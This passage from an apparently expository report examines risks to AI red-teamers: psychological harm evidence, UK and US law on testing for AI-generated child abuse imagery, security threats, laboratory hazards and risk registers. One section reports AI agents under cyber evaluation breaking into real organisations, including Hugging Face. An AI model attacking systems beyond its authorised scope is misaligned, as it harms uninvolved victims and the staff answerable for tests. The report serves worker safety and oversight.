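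### Who is missing from the data

Surveys can miss harm because badly affected people leave. Spence and colleagues found no link between time in the job and distress, but acknowledged that those who stay may be the ones who tolerate the work. A company that surveys only current red-teamers will have the same problem. Leaving out former staff makes a role look safer than it is, though they are harder to reach.

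Selection bias can also inflate estimates of harm. Spence and DeMarco suggest that people traumatised by moderation may have been more eager to answer the earlier open survey. Their own study, in which most of the workforce replied, found a lower rate, which is consistent with that explanation. But the two workforces may also have differed, or staff may have been reluctant to admit distress in a survey that managers had circulated, even though it was anonymous.

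The surveys asked moderators to estimate how often they saw upsetting material, and moderators who are already distressed may notice or remember more of it. Part of the apparent effect of exposure on distress could therefore be an effect of distress on reported exposure. Software logs would reduce this problem, but the surveys did not use them.

The questionnaires may not measure the same thing everywhere. Gonzalez and Matias reviewed 143 studies that validated psychological measures in related occupations and identified 12 measures that researchers could adapt for content reviewers. They found serious gaps in validation in the regions where much of the work takes place. A cut-off developed with British or American patients may misclassify moderators in Nairobi or Manila. Spence and colleagues designed their own secondary trauma scale because existing ones did not cover both secondary and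 vicarious trauma. Their scale has good internal consistency but no established cut-off, so researchers can use it to compare moderators but not to determine whether someone is ill.

Almost all these results come from a single point in time. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (2025) tracked moderators for 18 months, which makes it far more useful for estimating cumulative harm. However, the participants used a tailored psychological support programme throughout, so their results reflect the programme as well as the work.

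### Studies that include red-teamers

Alongside their survey, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 22 content workers, seven of whom did some red teaming, and then tested their recommendations in workshops with 14 participants. Only one workshop participant described themselves as an AI tester, and that person was a volunteer. The researchers ran the survey and interviews between June and August 2023 and did not ask participants who employed them.

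The survey used single questions about symptoms instead of a clinical scale. Average sleep quality was between "fair" and "good" (3.46 out of 5), and nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare (2.56 out of 7). Respondents with more hours of exposure a week tended to sleep worse (a correlation of 0.357, or roughly 13% of the variation in sleep), as did those with longer unbroken stretches (0.430, or roughly 18%). In a sample of 67, the difference between the correlations is too small to show that breaks matter more than total hours. Since only nine of the respondents did any red teaming, the correlations mainly describe moderators and labellers.

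The interviews are more informative about what red-teamers experience, and the worst accounts are severe. One interviewee described having to generate, test and sift through "the worst of the worst of the Internet". Interviews cannot show how common such experiences are. Records of who asks for help cannot show this either, because only five of the nine red-teamers surveyed had used professional support, although all nine had access to it.

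Results from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, look much more reassuring. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 American crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get a text-based assistant to say harmful things. At every turn of a conversation, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Around 50 people made about 80% of the attempts, an average of more than 600 each, so an average across all 324 workers would greatly understate their exposure.

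The researchers worried about harming the workers and interviewed trust and safety professionals before choosing safeguards. They warned workers about the content, encouraged them to stay within their own risk tolerance, and did not require them to work on any particular topic. They also recommended breaks, time limits and switching to less harmful tasks.

The researchers took more care over a second task, in which workers read and rated a sample of 1,000 transcripts. Reviewers had no control over what other people had written, so the researchers let them preview each transcript and skip any they did not want to read. They paid reviewers at least $20 an hour instead of by volume, and restricted the task to a small group who shared a chat channel with each other and research staff. The attackers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five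 conversations, and some used templates to finish faster.

After every ten tasks, the researchers invited reviewers to rate ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). "Upset" averaged 0.31, "ashamed" and "afraid" each averaged 0.24, and "attentive" averaged 1.73. Some reviewers wrote that the tasks were fun.

Pendse and colleagues describe these as ratings by red-teamers, but they come from 49 survey responses by 15 people who did the review task. Ganguli and colleagues say that the attackers also enjoyed their work, but publish no comparable ratings for them. The survey was optional, reviewers answered it sporadically, and anyone who disliked the task could stop doing it. The survey also asked how the task had just made people feel, so it would not detect nightmares a month later or a gradual change in outlook.

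The work was also milder than much of what testers do now. It involved no images, and the largest model had 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In the sample that reviewers tagged, child abuse and sexual exploitation were among the less common subjects. The study is some evidence that adults can do short, varied, text-based red teaming without much immediate distress if they choose their own topics. It does not show that employees would cope as well with spending months eliciting violent images on topics set by a manager.

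### Whether playing the attacker adds harm

Pendse and colleagues argue that adopting an attacker's perspective and helping to create harmful material carry a risk that moderation does not. They think doing this can cause guilt and shame, in addition to the effects of seeing the material. If they are right, rates of psychological harm among moderators will underestimate the rates among red-teamers who work the same hours with the same content.

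Their argument begins with research on people who have done real harm. American veterans who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than those who had not, even after researchers adjusted for exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers also have higher rates of depression and anxiety, which Pendse and colleagues connect to the workers' part in killing animals. The studies of veterans suggest that taking part in violence can affect people separately from witnessing it. They are little help in estimating the effect on testers, who have no real victim to feel guilty about.

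The virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment addresses that objection more directly. Slater and colleagues asked participants to give electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she made a mistake in a memory test. Participants knew she was not real but still showed physical and behavioural signs of stress. Those who communicated with her only through text also showed stress, but less of it.

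So people can react to simulated cruelty even when they know it is simulated. But stress during an experiment is very different from lasting illness, and many people's hearts race during a horror film without any suffering afterwards. The experiment also involved a character whom the participant appeared to hurt. This makes it much more like a test in which someone abuses a chatbot that pleads with them to stop than one in which they ask a model for a racist speech and it readily writes one.

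The evidence from actors is weaker. Pendse and colleagues discuss actors mainly to borrow their techniques for leaving a role behind after a performance. The existence of such techniques suggests that actors find roles hard to shake off, but it does not show how often playing a villain makes them ill.

Accounts from red-teamers are more relevant. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had done red teaming, wrote in the Boston Globe in January 2024 that it took a deep emotional toll, and described an image of a dead face that they expected to remember for far too long. This supports the claim that red teaming can hurt people, but their example is an image they saw rather than a prompt they wrote. Jim Nightingale's case is similar, because he had not asked for the images that upset him. The *AURA* participant who preferred prepared prompts is better evidence that writing the prompts has a separate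 effect.

However, red-teamers often choose how to approach a problem, can see that a discovery led to a fix, and know that no real person was hurt in making a synthetic image. Moderators usually have strict quotas and no way to help the people they see. Research on other jobs links low control to depression, so red-teamers' greater freedom might offset some of the harm from role-playing. To separate the two effects, researchers could randomly assign testers to write harmful prompts or to run prompts written by someone else, then show both groups the same outputs.

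For now, an organisation should record role-playing as a separate kind of exposure and assume that it adds some risk. The argument for this is plausible enough to justify ranking jobs that involve role-playing as riskier, but it gives no basis for multiplying a moderator's rate of harm by any particular number.

### Text, images and long conversations

Most people in this work handle both text and images. In *AURA*, eight of the nine red-teamers worked with text and six with images, so the survey could not separate the effects of the two. The virtual Milgram experiment suggests that seeing and hearing a victim is more stressful than reading about one, and Anthropic's text-only reviewers reported little distress. However, neither source compared reading with viewing equivalent AI outputs over months.

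Text can cause harm. Gonzalez and Matias cite a review of 15 studies in which 45% of people working with refugees and other displaced people had secondary traumatic stress, including intrusive re-experiencing of stories they had only heard. Those workers had met the people whose stories they heard, which presumably made the stories harder to put aside. Research has also linked hate speech, much of which is written, to intrusive thoughts and watchfulness. An organisation can reasonably rank images and video as riskier than text of similar severity, but it should not assume that a text-only role is safe.

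Gauthier and colleagues measured how vividly people picture what they read because earlier research had linked strong mental imagery to intrusive memories. Vividness was not a consistent predictor across their samples, so there is little basis for using it to decide who should read violent text.

Much less is known about testers who spend weeks talking to a persuasive model, or to one designed to act like a friend or partner. The moderator surveys asked about distressing content, and a long, affectionate conversation may contain none. Pendse and colleagues mention cases in which chatbots' replies may have influenced users to harm themselves. Testers have a professional purpose and usually have colleagues to talk to, which ought to help, but moderators also know that they are looking at propaganda and abuse, and some still report changes in how they see the world. The risk statement should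 list this hazard as unmeasured, because omitting it for lack of a rate would amount to estimating the risk at zero. The organisation should at least log how long each tester spends with the same persona.

### An estimate for a team

The evidence supports a rough ranking of roles. The order below is a judgement based on the moderator surveys and weaker evidence about images, role-playing and choice.

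| Role | Expected psychological risk | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teamer who elicits and views graphic images or video most days, especially one who also labels such material | Highest | Moderator surveys, plus the role-play argument |
| Labeller or moderator who reviews graphic images or video most days | High | Gauthier and colleagues; Spence and DeMarco |
| Red-teamer who role-plays abusers or extremists in text most days | Moderate to high, very uncertain | Interviews by Zhang and colleagues |
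| Occasional text tester who chooses topics and can stop | Lower | Ganguli and colleagues |
| Expert who reads technical cyber or chemical outputs | Probably close to other skilled office work | No direct measurement in these studies |

The gap between the first two roles is the least certain. A full-time labeller may see several times as much material as a red-teamer who works on it for 15 hours a week, and the harm from that extra exposure could outweigh any harm from role-playing. The last row covers only harm from the content itself. An expert may still be under severe strain from knowing something dangerous or from believing that a mistake could contribute to many deaths.

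For the first two roles, the two Spence surveys give a starting range of 24% to 35% of staff with moderate-to-severe distress at any one time, or two to four people in a team of ten. The results from Gauthier and colleagues suggest that two or three of the ten would score above the cut-off for probable PTSD, and that these would largely be the same people who have moderate-to-severe distress. The figures could be higher for a team in which everyone is exposed daily, because fewer than a third of the moderators in the company survey were exposed daily.

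The work will not have caused all of that distress. Spence and DeMarco cite a study in which 17.2% of students scored in the same moderate-to-severe range, which would be nearly two in a team of ten. Students are a poor match for employed adults, but the comparison shows why an organisation can't assume that the job caused every tester's distress. Within the company, about 65% of moderators with daily exposure scored above the healthy-to-low range, compared with 34% of everyone else. If exposure caused that whole difference, it would give about three more people in every ten at least mild distress. Some of the difference probably has other causes, so three is better treated as a high estimate than as a forecast.

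The lower rows do not justify numerical rates. For text-based role-playing, an organisation could use a planning range that runs from the ordinary rate of distress in a comparable workforce up to the moderator range, then narrow it with its own data. A small team will provide that data slowly. If one in four people in a role became seriously distressed, independently of each other, a team of five would still have about a 24% chance of no cases at all. The role may therefore be risky even if a manager correctly reports that nobody on the team has had a problem.

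None of these studies identifies a safe dose. The rise in distress between weekly and daily exposure is a reason to avoid daily contact with graphic material, but the researchers asked only how often moderators were exposed and did not test limits of one, two or four hours. Some people in the least exposed group were also distressed. An employer can tell a tester that less exposure is probably safer, but has no evidence that two hours a day will do no harm.

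## Estimating legal, security and physical risks

Psychological harm tends to rise with exposure, but a tester could commit a serious crime with the first image. Blackmail, violence and laboratory accidents also depend more on single events than on hours worked. Most testers will never experience any of these, so an organisation has to estimate the risks from what the law forbids, what has happened to people in similar jobs, and how each event could occur.

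### When a test is itself a crime

Child sexual abuse material creates the greatest legal danger for testers. In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent photograph of a child, and the Criminal Justice Act 1988 makes it an offence to possess one. In 1994 Parliament extended the 1978 Act to "pseudo-photographs", which are images that look like photographs, however they were made. Prosecutors therefore do not have to show that a real child was involved. Images that look like drawings may instead be "prohibited images" under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009. Daniel Jackson, a criminal lawyer quoted in Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, thinks that AI images increasingly fall between the two categories, which can make it unclear which offence applies. A tester would probably still be committing one of them.

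English courts interpret "making" an indecent image of a child broadly. In *R v Smith* and *R v Jayson* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that a person makes such an image by deliberately displaying it on a screen, knowing that it is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child. On that reasoning, a tester who asks a model for such an image and gets one has made it.

Images created by accident are harder to classify. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, says in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that testers could commit an offence by inadvertently creating criminal images. This may overstate the risk from the first image, because a tester who had no reason to expect it lacks the knowledge the offence requires. But testers usually run a surprising prompt again to see whether the result repeats, and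 by then they know what is likely to appear. Saving the first image as evidence may also count as possessing it.

Making such an image carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, and adults convicted of it usually have to register as sex offenders. The Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to any prosecution, and seems unlikely to consent readily if the tester followed a safety protocol and reported the result. The tester would still depend on a prosecutor's discretion. An investigation could also do serious damage without a charge, for instance if police seized the tester's devices or social workers restricted the tester's contact with their children.

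The 1978 Act has an exception for people who need to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime, so AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, slightly overstated the law when it described creating or possessing this material as illegal "in all contexts". A red-teamer could argue that safety testing prevents crime, but would have to prove that making the image was necessary, and no court appears to have accepted this argument for AI testing. The Home Office was more careful in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), writing that companies are either legally blocked from such testing or "face significant legal risk".

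### The British testing defence

Under section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, the Secretary of State may make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The defence can cover investigating whether somebody built or adapted a tool to produce prohibited material, and testing whether a tool could produce it. AI developers need the defence more for the second activity, because they want to know what a general-purpose model might do if someone misused it.

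The government intends to authorise few testers. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers will be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. AISI expects "a small number of organisations" to qualify, and the Home Office memorandum allows for testers inside government departments. A small security firm may not be included. Red-teamers supplied by a contractor to an authorised developer may not be protected either, because ministers have not yet settled whether one company's authorisation covers another company's staff.

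Ministers may attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it, and vary, suspend or withdraw it. They may also create criminal offences for breaching the conditions, punishable only by a fine. In its memorandum, the Home Office justified this power by citing the risk that an authorised tester would fail "substantially to comply with imposed safety conditions".

A breach of the regulations may lead to worse than a fine. If the regulations protect testers only while they comply with every condition, a tester who stores an image on the wrong server could lose the defence and be open to prosecution for the original offence, with a possible ten years in prison. If the defence doesn't depend on meeting every condition, the same mistake might lead only to the fine. The Act allows either arrangement, so an employer needs to know which one applies before it can tell staff how much they risk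 by making a mistake.

When the government announced the plan, it promised an expert group. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) lists the group's tasks as protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks of illegal content and supporting the wellbeing of researchers whom the testing might affect emotionally. Section 111 leaves the content of the conditions open, so ministers could require psychological support but do not have to. The Home Office expected the conditions to be "technical in nature", so employers take a risk if they wait for the government to design their welfare arrangements.

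The power to make regulations came into force on 29 June 2026, but testers have no defence until ministers use it. Both Houses of Parliament must first approve a draft, and there is no sign that they have done so. An organisation in London should assume that its testers are in the same legal position as before the Act, and check again before planning work that depends on the defence.

In some respects, testers' legal position has become worse. According to *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm PCB Byrne, possessing pornographic images of strangulation, of sex between relatives or of people pretending to be under 16 became an offence on 6 November 2026. The ban includes AI-generated images that a reasonable person would take to show real people. A tester can escape conviction by proving a legitimate reason for having the image, which is a more promising defence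 for a safety researcher than anything in the 1978 Act, but the tester would still have to explain the work in court.

The planned testing defence could apply to a long list of offences, including extreme pornography and the creation of fake intimate images of adults. In the summer of 2026, the list included the strangulation offence but did not appear to include the other two new offences, which ministers can add by regulation. The list also includes requesting a fake intimate image of an adult, so a tester might conceivably be at risk for writing a prompt that the model refused.

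Evaluators may also take a legal risk when they retrain a model to remove its safeguards and see the worst it could do. Under section 72 of the Act, which was not yet in force in the summer of 2026, anyone who adapts a program for creating child abuse images could go to prison for up to five years. The Home Office promised in a factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and was aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse. But a court would apply the section itself, which covers any "person" and has no general exception for developers. An evaluator could argue that the purpose was to prevent crime, but would again have to prove it. Managers and directors who consented to the offence could also be liable.

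The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners want more than the government has offered. One possibility is to make such testing compulsory for developers. That could protect more children, but more people would have to do the work, and employers would find it harder to let them refuse.

### The United States

US federal law leads to a similar result through different rules. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual images made without any real child. Congress then passed narrower provisions covering computer-generated images that viewers cannot distinguish from images of a real child, and obscene depictions of child sexual abuse of any kind, including drawings. Federal law also covers images altered to show an identifiable child. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied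 on an older ruling about what people may keep at home to dismiss a charge against a man accused of privately possessing obscene AI images, and prosecutors appealed. Even if the judge was right, a company that makes images on its own servers and shares them among staff could hardly rely on a protection for private possession at home.

These laws contain no exception for safety testing. One federal possession offence has a narrow defence for people who have fewer than three images and promptly destroy them, or report them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. The defence might help a tester who unexpectedly gets a single image, but it would not help someone whose job is to run a thousand prompts. A tester who shows the image to a supervisor to ask what to do may also lose the defence.

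Arkansas's law on AI-generated child abuse material includes an exception for testing. However, a state cannot excuse a federal crime, so a tester who relied on the exception could still face federal charges. Congress does not appear to have created a safe harbour for such testing, a rule that would protect testers from liability if they met set conditions.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford University researcher who studies the law on AI-generated child abuse material, has argued that Congress should create legal protection for developers who test whether their models can produce it. Fear of prosecution discourages developers from testing properly, so they may release models without knowing whether users can make such material with them. Her argument holds even if prosecutors never charge a tester, because a company's lawyers may forbid the work when they cannot rule out a charge, and the public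 then loses the benefit of the test.

An authorisation scheme like the British one would largely prevent offenders from passing themselves off as testers, because nobody could claim the status after an arrest. The concern that testing creates new abuse images is harder to address. A model may reproduce the face of a real child, or may have learned from photographs of real abuse, and thieves or careless staff could spread what it produces. A safe harbour might also weaken developers' incentive to remove such photographs from their training data, if they could point to extensive testing instead.

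Legal protection has another disadvantage for staff. An employer cannot properly ask anyone to do illegal work, so legalising the work lets employers ask for it and takes away testers' simplest reason to refuse. The case for a safe harbour is still strong, because the law on testing will not deter the people most likely to misuse a model. But removing the risk of prosecution will expose more testers to psychological risk, so lawmakers should also require employers to manage that risk.

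### Testing without making the material

Until the law changes, developers mostly have to test something lawful that resembles the dangerous behaviour. They can check whether an image model produces sexual pictures of people who are clearly adults, and whether it can depict children in everyday scenes. If it can do both, it may be able to combine them. Developers can also disconnect the image generator, so that no image is made or viewed, and send prohibited requests only to the software that screens prompts to count how many it lets through.

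AISI has called the indirect methods available to most companies imperfect. Mindgard found that an innocuous request could produce violent images, which suggests that a model that refuses all adult nudity may still produce an abusive image in response to an unusual prompt. A screening test also covers only prompts the developer has thought of. Lawful substitutes reduce the risk to staff but leave some uncertainty about the risk to children, and a developer should tell whoever decides on the model's release how large that uncertainty is.

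A lawyer needs to check each substitute against the law of each country where staff will use it. Some countries, including Canada and Australia, prohibit certain written descriptions of child sexual abuse, so a test that avoids pictures may still produce illegal text.

Even a lawful test can produce an illegal output by accident. The tester may then want to keep it as evidence, delete it to avoid possession, or show it to a colleague, and any of these could be the wrong decision. US online services must report apparent child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a clearing house for such reports, and preserve what they report for a year. It is less clear how this duty applies to an image that a developer's employee produces on an internal system, and testers should not have to work that out alone after such an image appears.

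In 2026 the Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies that works against online child abuse, issued a reporting template. A standard form lets a company decide in advance what its staff will record and who will send the report. If a model generated an abuse image during a test, the report should say so clearly, because investigators could otherwise spend days looking for a child who does not exist. But reporting an image does not give the tester general immunity for having made it, so a company can use a template to handle accidents but not to justify deliberate testing.

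### Terrorism, weapons and computer misuse

Testers have better defences for handling terrorist material. Under section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000, people can go to prison for up to 15 years for possessing or viewing information likely to be useful to a terrorist, even if they have no terrorist purpose. The offence does not apply to someone with a reasonable excuse, and the Act expressly recognises academic research and journalism as reasonable excuses. Once a defendant produces enough evidence of an excuse, the prosecution has to disprove it. A dated assignment explaining why a tester needed a bomb-making manual would be useful evidence, but much less so if police found the manual on the tester's laptop at home a year later.

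Export controls may limit who can see an output about weapons. Under US rules, an American company can "export" controlled technical information by showing it to a foreign colleague in the same room. A team that tests chemical or biological questions may therefore need to know its members' nationalities before it shares a screen, which is awkward and, if managers handle it badly, discriminatory. The company must check what the rules require for the specific information, and cannot simply exclude every foreign tester from the project.

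US law on nuclear weapons goes further, restricting certain design information from the moment it exists, even if a private person or a machine produced it without access to any secret. A tester without security clearance may not be able to tell whether a model has produced restricted information or plausible nonsense. Anthropic dealt with this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, whose experts could judge the answers. This division of work is sensible because the company's own staff could not safely make that judgement.

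The legal risk of cyber testing depends more on permission than on content. A tester has permission to attack the employer's computers, but usually not a stranger's. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no general defence for security researchers who act in the public interest. The US Department of Justice told its prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits.

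In all these areas, the legal risk falls first on the person who carries out the act. An employer can pay for an employee's lawyer, but the employee would still have to serve any prison sentence.

### Threats from outside

A thief who wants dangerous knowledge, or access to a model without safeguards, may find it easier to approach a tester than to break into a data centre. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, lists bribery and extortion of staff among the ways an attacker might steal an advanced model. The report assesses what attackers could do and does not estimate how often such attacks occur.

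In 2021 Google reported that hackers backed by the North Korean government had targeted people who study software flaws. The hackers built credible online identities as fellow researchers, contacted their targets and infected some of their computers with malware. AI testers who specialise in cyberattacks have similar knowledge and also work with strangers online, so this case is more relevant to them than to someone who labels violent images.

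The documented physical threats at AI companies were against an employer and its best-known executive. *Wired* reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had told employees at its San Francisco offices to stay inside after someone allegedly expressed interest in harming its staff. In April 2026 somebody threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Neither case suggests that anyone was after a tester's specialist knowledge, so a receptionist at the same office might have been in as much danger as a red-teamer.

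An organisation should therefore estimate a tester's security risk from what the person can access, what they know and how easy they are to find. A tester may rate high on one of these and low on another. For example, an expert who can recognise a working weapon design may be unknown outside a small field, while a tester who publishes findings under their own name may attract a great deal of abuse despite holding nothing worth stealing. Letting only five people use a model without its safeguards makes the model safer overall, but it also makes each of them a more valuable target for a thief. Family members can also be at risk, even though they did not agree to do the work.

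Secrecy can also harm testers' careers. Testers with hazardous knowledge may be unable to publish their best work or describe it to another employer. Some Americans with security clearances have to submit their writing for government review for the rest of their lives. An academic who spends three years on secret evaluations may return with a large gap in their publication record, and a young researcher may never build one. These losses are far more likely than kidnapping, and an organisation can estimate them quite well by recording how many former testers got permission to publish, how long it took and how many were refused.

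The estimate also has to cover the tester's obligations after leaving the job. A tester who has learned how to make something dangerous will still know it afterward. If the restrictions on that knowledge last ten years but the employer's help with security ends on the last day of work, the former tester bears the remaining risk alone.

### When an AI agent attacks somebody else

In 2026, cyber evaluations harmed organisations that had not agreed to take part. In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The AI evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to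 Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

A human tester who broke into a company would know it, but staff may not know when agents they run do the same. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In those four days, people at OpenAI could have read about the crime in the news without realising that their employer's test had caused it.

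Hacking laws generally require some knowledge or intent, so a tester who reasonably believed that a test network was isolated from the outside world would have a good defense to a criminal charge. The defense would be weaker if the tester had seen a warning that the network was open, or had left the agents running after finding out. No individual tester appears to have been prosecuted over these incidents, but two developers' experience in a single year is a poor basis for predicting how prosecutors will treat future incidents.

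An investigation can harm staff even if they are never charged. Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry. Employees involved in such an inquiry may have to preserve private messages, give interviews and explain decisions that somebody else made. The company's lawyers represent the company, whose interests may differ from those of the engineer who set up the test. For example, the company could attribute the incident to a misconfiguration and name that engineer as responsible.

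The person who starts an evaluation is usually the easiest to identify, since their account appears in the logs. But another engineer may have built the network, a manager may have shortened the checks to meet a launch date, and an outside supplier may have provided the targets. The person who started the evaluation will tend to get the blame unless the organisation has recorded who was responsible for each decision. The estimate for a cyber tester should therefore include the chance of being held responsible for someone else's mistake. Junior staff and contractors face more of this risk because they have less power to insist on further checks and less money for their own lawyer.

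The outsiders in these cases suffered the direct harm, and their losses should count for more than a tester's embarrassment. But staff also face a personal risk, which an organisation may overlook. They need to know about it before they start the agents, particularly if they will have to answer for what the agents do overnight.

### Work in laboratories

Most testers never enter a laboratory, but some studies test whether AI models help people do laboratory biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from genetic material. The AI group did not do significantly better on the main measure, completion of the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of them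 achieved compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

Modelling the process removed much of the danger from the start, because the researchers could observe whether novices had the relevant skills without asking them to make a pathogen capable of starting an outbreak. Any trial of this type still has ordinary laboratory hazards, such as sharp instruments, irritant chemicals and contaminated cultures, and novices are more likely than trained staff to mishandle them.

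The low completion rates are useful for estimating risk as well as for judging AI. About 94% of participants failed to complete the core sequence. Many laboratory failures hurt nobody, but organisers of a similar trial should expect frequent mistakes and choose materials that make those mistakes harmless. Because so few participants could follow the experimental instructions to the end, organisers should not rely on novices to follow the safety instructions perfectly.

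In a trial of AI assistance, unlike a normal training course, researchers have a reason to stay silent when a novice needs help. The model may confidently recommend the wrong chemical, and a supervisor who corrects the participant will change the result of the experiment. Researchers should agree before the trial which errors supervisors will always interrupt, and accept the loss of data. Supervisors need protection too, because they will have to reach across the bench to stop a dangerous mistake.

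In other fields, a single accident has both killed a worker and exposed a colleague to prosecution. In December 2008 Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, was transferring a chemical that ignites on contact with air when it set fire to her clothes. She was not wearing a laboratory coat, and she died 18 days later. Prosecutors brought criminal charges against the university's governing board and her supervisor, Patrick Harran. After years of legal jeopardy, Harran avoided a trial by agreeing to conditions that included community service.

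Laboratory infections are harder to count. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell et al., 2023) found published reports of 309 infected people, eight of whom died. These numbers don't give an infection rate, because nobody knows how many people worked with the organisms or how many infections went unreported. Still, trained professionals sometimes infect themselves, which is a good reason to keep novices away from dangerous organisms.

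### Recording a risk when nobody knows its frequency

Many employers score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for severity, then multiply the two. This works badly for rare events. Suppose a manager doesn't know how likely a tester is to be coerced, but scores the likelihood as 1, or very unlikely, because it has never happened there. Even with a severity of 5, coercion scores only 5 and ranks below eye strain, which scores 8 (4 for likelihood and 2 for severity).

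A small team's clean record is weak evidence that these risks are low, as it is for psychological harm. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate how high a risk could be when an event has never occurred. If a team has worked for *n* person-years without the event, the highest plausible annual rate is about 3/*n*. At an annual rate *r*, the probability of no events in *n* person-years is roughly e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. If twelve testers have worked for two years, or 24 person-years in total, and none has been threatened, the true rate could still be as high as 12.5% a year.

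The same calculation applies to laboratory trials. Even if none of the 153 participants in a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues was hurt, the chance of serious injury could still be nearly 2% per person. It is probably much lower because the tasks were designed to be safe, but 153 participants are too few to show this.

Small individual risks also add up across a workforce. If each tester has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously threatened in a year, an individual may reasonably not worry about it. But an organisation with 50 testers has about a 39% chance that at least one will be seriously threatened over ten years, so it should plan for this even if it doesn't expect it in any given year.

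It is better to keep likelihood and severity apart, and to write down what supports each of them. The entries below are examples.

| Event | Evidence that it can happen | Entry for likelihood | Who bears the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tester deliberately makes an illegal image of a child | The act is the offence | None: prohibited unless a lawyer confirms that the law permits it | The tester, and possibly managers who agreed |
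| An outsider coerces a tester to gain access to a model | Hackers have targeted security researchers | Unknown, but plausible for anyone with privileged access | The tester and their family |
| An agent under test breaks into a real organisation | Several cases at two developers in 2026 | It has happened, but the total number of tests is unknown | The victims, then staff who ran or approved the test |
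| A laboratory worker suffers a serious injury or infection | Deaths in other laboratories | Unknown, with an upper bound from the organisation's own records | The worker, colleagues nearby and possibly the supervisor |

The first row has no probability because an employer should not calculate how likely its staff are to be caught. If an act is illegal, a low chance of prosecution does not make it acceptable to ask staff to do it. Where the law is uncertain, the entry should record the lawyer's opinion, its date, the country it covers and the facts the lawyer assumed.

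When a list of risks is full of unknowns, a manager can decide what to fix first by counting how many separate things would have to go wrong for each risk. If a single wrong network setting would let an agent reach the internet, that risk should come before one that requires three independent safeguards to fail. Safeguards should be counted separately only if they are independent. Two filters that the same engineer configured from the same faulty instructions may fail together.

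Near misses happen more often than disasters, so they can make risk estimates less uncertain. They help show how a serious event could begin, as when a supposedly isolated machine is found to have an internet connection, a stranger asks a tester detailed questions about access, or a glove tears but no infection follows. Staff will report near misses only if they do not expect to be punished, so a sudden fall in reports may mean that the work has become safer or that staff have become afraid to report.

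## Reducing exposure before asking staff to accept it

Once an organisation has listed the risks of a role, it can often remove some of them before anyone has to accept them. Safety engineers rank protective measures in a "hierarchy of controls". The most reliable option is to eliminate the hazard. If that is impossible, the employer looks for a less dangerous substitute, then for an engineering control that puts a barrier between the worker and the hazard. Next come organisational controls, which change who does the work, when and for how long. Measures that protect the individual come last. EU law sets a similar order.

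In AI testing, the individual measure is usually counselling. It protects testers less than a respirator protects workers in a dusty factory, because it normally begins after the tester has seen the image. It also helps only if the tester notices a problem, trusts the counsellor and has time to go. Counselling cannot prevent a prosecution, a blackmail attempt or a laboratory fire. Employers should still provide it, since the other measures rarely remove all exposure and people who become ill need treatment.

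### Dropping tests that would change nothing

The easiest way to protect staff is to skip tests whose results would change no decision. Before approving a test, a manager can check for this by writing down which decision it will inform and what result would change that decision.

Suppose a developer will release an image model only if fewer than 1% of a large set of prompts produce gory pictures, and ten of the first fifty prompts, picked at random, do so. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of ten or more failures would be less than one in a billion. Testing the remaining prompts would expose testers to more gore without affecting the release. Engineers might still want more failures to help them fix the model, but that is a separate decision. They can say how many they need, and software may be able to collect them without anyone looking.

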